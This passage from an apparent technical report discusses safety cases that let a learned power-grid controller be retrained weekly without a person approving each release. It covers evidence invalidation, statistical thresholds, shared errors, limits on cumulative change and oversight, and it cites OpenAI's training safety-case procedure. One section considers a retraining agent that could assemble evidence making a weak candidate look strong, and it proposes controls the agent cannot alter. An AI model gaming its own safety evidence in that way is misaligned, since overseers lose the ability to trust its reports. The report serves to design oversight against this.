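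The query can find evidence only by its tags. Suppose engineers checked the 33,661 permitted layouts with 1,950 megawatts of solar power and tagged that check "line limits" but not "solar capacity". The March query would miss it, and the pipeline would keep using a list of safe layouts for a grid with less solar power. For the battery, the query would return an empty list because no evidence would have the tag "battery". A carelessly written program could treat that result as "nothing affected", so Estmark should treat an unknown tag as a reason to stop.

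Cheng and colleagues recognise that an argument can have gaps and suggest repeating some of the original tests even when the query finds nothing wrong. They built a working prototype but didn't measure how often it misses evidence that a change has invalidated. Estmark could measure this by planting changes with known effects, just as it plants faulty candidates for its reviewers.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

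Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for systems that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

- a formal change-control procedure governs the update, including rollback;
- the new version shows no statistically significant loss of safety compared with the previous version or an alternative system;
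- safety performance indicators stay within bounds that people set in advance;
- an audit trail confirms that somebody or something revalidated and approved the updated case.

A safety performance indicator is a live measurement tied to a particular claim. Estmark's stop conditions already include several, such as how often staff reverse the controller's actions and how far simulated flows differ from measured ones. The number of actions the filter blocks each week would be useful to add, because a rise from 5 to 20 might reveal a problem before an unsafe action got through. Indicators are less informative in calm weeks, when even a poor controller has little chance to go wrong.

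Estmark should tighten the version comparison before using it, because "no statistically significant loss" is easier to achieve with less testing. If daily costs vary as much as in the earlier example, a measured loss of up to about €660 a day would pass with 400 test days, and one of nearly €2,100 a day would pass with 40. The candidate should instead show, with 95% confidence, that any loss is smaller than a fixed margin. Lee and colleagues use this kind of test in another of their patterns. To prevent gradual deterioration, the comparison should also include every approved version.

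The fourth support does not settle the main dispute, because Lee and colleagues don't specify whether a person has to approve the updated case each time. If a person must approve it, the pattern does not permit unattended updates. If a program may approve it instead, the case has to show that the program can be trusted with that decision.

The pattern is also untested on a plant. Lee and colleagues' only case study uses a different pattern, in software that scores bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, reviewers' scores were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with the software and 3.0% without it, a difference of less than half a bid.

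### A case for one kind of update at Estmark

Estmark should begin with weekly retraining of the northern controller as ordinary solar farms connect, because it understands this kind of update best. The top claim could be: "Any controller released under this procedure is at most a stated margin more likely to cause a line to disconnect than the last controller that people reviewed in full." The claim would not cover new types of equipment or a grid with two or more major lines out of service.

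The five sub-claims below support it. The numbers are invented and mostly come from the retraining specification.

| Sub-claim | Evidence required | What voids it | What the pipeline must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the training data is genuine and still includes the conditions that matter | Fingerprints that match the protected copy; at least 20% winter days; every listed storm and outage present; no more than 2% of readings discarded | A mismatch; a missing emergency; readings discarded during an alarm without a person's agreement | Reject the candidate, keep the current controller and call an engineer |
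| Simulator: the simulator fits the grid closely enough for this kind of update | Solar capacity within 1% of the register; flows within 3% of measurements; similar results from a second simulator that other engineers maintain | New equipment; a changed line limit; flows outside the 3% | Stop all releases, find every piece of evidence that depends on the change, and check the controller in service too |
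| Threshold: the candidate is not worse than any approved version by more than the margin | Results on the hidden test days and on a separate set of emergencies; a count of all attempts | A leak of the test days; a changed test; too many attempts | Refuse all candidates until engineers have replaced the test |
| Release: only the tested file can enter service, and the old one can return | Matching fingerprints; a complete audit trail; eight hours of shadow running; a successful rollback drill in the past month | A mismatch; a missing record; a failed drill; any change to the release program | Refuse the release; if the wrong file is already running, restore the last approved version that still passes every check |
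| Run-time protection: separate mechanisms stop harmful actions | Trials with deliberately faulty controllers; separately maintained line limits; relay settings checked for every permitted layout | A changed filter or relay setting; a changed line limit; a harmful action that got through | Switch the learned controller off and hand over to the control room until people have repeated the trials |

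In the week of the March solar farm, the pipeline updates the simulator, trains a candidate and produces new evidence for the simulator and threshold claims. It also repeats the routine checks on the data and the release. The trials of run-time protection remain valid if engineers ran them across the full range of 1,900 to 2,300 megawatts. If every check passes, the release program puts the candidate into service.

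The effects are much wider if engineers find that repair work has reduced one line's limit. This voids the claims about the simulator and run-time protection, because the latest test results and the list of permitted layouts don't match the real grid. The case for the current controller has lapsed as well, so keeping it is no longer a cautious response. The control room has to take over until engineers have corrected the limit in every system and repeated the checks.

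The top claim depends partly on things outside Estmark's control. Salay and colleagues assume that every other component in the vehicle works as designed, and Estmark must similarly assume that the neighbouring operator's software behaves as it did during the tests. The case should therefore include an agreement that the neighbour will give notice of each change to its software, and should lapse if the neighbour withdraws from that agreement.

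### Evidence from the software under judgement

Much of the evidence comes from the pipeline. The retraining agent selects the data, configures the simulator and writes a record of its work. If it also assembled the safety case, it could make a weak candidate look strong without recording anything false. Lee and colleagues list independence among the qualities evidence needs, but also propose a tool that updates the case automatically after each round of testing.

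Estmark can have people write the safety case's claims and arguments and let the pipeline fill in only the results. Those results come from programs that the agent can't change, and the agent's own explanations don't count as evidence. If a result doesn't fit the argument's structure, the pipeline stops.

A fingerprint shows that nobody altered the training data, but not that the agent chose it well. To check the agent's choices, Estmark depends on tests the agent hasn't influenced. An independent team could write a new set of emergency tests for each 26-week period, as in the York method, and keep them on a separate machine. The team would not approve individual candidates.

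### Shared errors and sub-claims that fail together

The table makes the five sub-claims look like separate supports, but the lower line limit undermined most of them at once. The earlier sum shows how much this matters. The controller acts harmfully on 20 × 1/200 = 0.1 evenings a year, and the protection misses 1 harmful action in 50, which gives one harmful event every 500 years. Now suppose that 1 harmful action in 10 comes from a mistake that the protection shares, so that it always misses those. The chance of a miss becomes

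0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.118,

and harmful events occur about once every 85 years.

Improving the filter so that it missed only 1 in 500 of the other harmful actions would raise the figure only from 85 years to about 98. Estmark would gain far more by finding the shared mistake, so the safety case needs evidence about what the training simulator, the tests and the protection have in common.

A second simulator would catch programming errors and bad settings in the first, but if both take their line limits from the same asset records, they will share any errors in those records. It is better to have different engineers maintain a separate set of limits, although they may have copied the original figures from the same old survey. The most independent evidence comes from the grid itself. Estmark could measure the temperature and sag of a sample of lines each year, and compare both simulators'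 predictions with what happened in real disturbances.

### Rare events

Field data can't settle how the retraining process performs in a severe storm, because 26 quiet weeks provide 26 trials in quiet conditions only. If a dangerous storm comes every two years, the process may not face one until long after the specification has expired and several thousand kilometres of line have changed.

Estmark could fill the gap with simulated storms, but then the claim about storms depends almost entirely on the simulator. Narrowing the claim is more reliable. The case above excludes a grid with two or more major lines out, so the controller has to hand over to the control room in those conditions. Estmark then needs evidence that the handover works, which it can get through practice, instead of evidence about how every future controller would handle a storm. The drawback is that Estmark loses the learned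 controller when manual operation is expensive.

### Limits on cumulative change

Small weekly changes can add up to a controller that nobody has reviewed. One way to limit this is to keep a fixed set of 10,000 grid states and count the share in which two controllers choose different actions. If d(c, c′) is that share, the difference between the k-th update and the last fully reviewed controller c₀ satisfies

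d(cₖ, c₀) ≤ d(c₁, c₀) + d(c₂, c₁) + … + d(cₖ, cₖ₋₁).

With a limit of 2% on each weekly change, 26 updates could therefore alter the action in up to 52% of the states. Estmark could add a limit of 10% on the total difference from c₀. The pipeline couldn't exceed that before the sixth update, and it might take much longer if later updates changed the same states again. Once a candidate exceeded the limit, people would carry out the full 16-hour review, and the accepted candidate would become the new c₀.

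The count weights all states equally. If 50 of the 10,000 states are emergencies, a candidate could change its action in every one of them and use only a quarter of the weekly limit. Emergency states need a separate, stricter limit, perhaps with a person reviewing every change. The limits also give no protection if the grid changes while the controller stays the same, so they can't replace the expiry date.

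### Who would accept the case

Estmark's managers could accept the safety case themselves, but they gain from faster updates. Lee and colleagues propose that government assurance bodies or accredited third parties check that each case is complete, its evidence is genuine and its controls still work. A registry would store the accepted versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes. The proposal does not specify which organisation would do the checking for a power grid.

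OpenAI has faced a related problem in training its most advanced models, which keep changing during a training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any such reinforcement-learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from another team writes a report objecting to the case, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI begins a plan to pause all affected runs. The guidelines cover training but not deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes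 it had introduced.

Estmark could copy the objection report and the plan for pausing. But OpenAI's procedure has senior people decide whether a run goes ahead, so it is a precedent for updating a safety case but not for unattended release.

It is unclear whether any infrastructure regulator has accepted a safety case for unattended retraining. Cheng and colleagues describe the material a developer would show a certification authority, but report only a research prototype. Imrie and colleagues used a simulated vehicle. The closest legal precedent is the FDA's authorisation of change plans for medical devices. An operator would have to ask its own regulator. It could reasonably start with a single class of update, an early expiry date and a person still approving each release while the operator builds a record of how the process performs.
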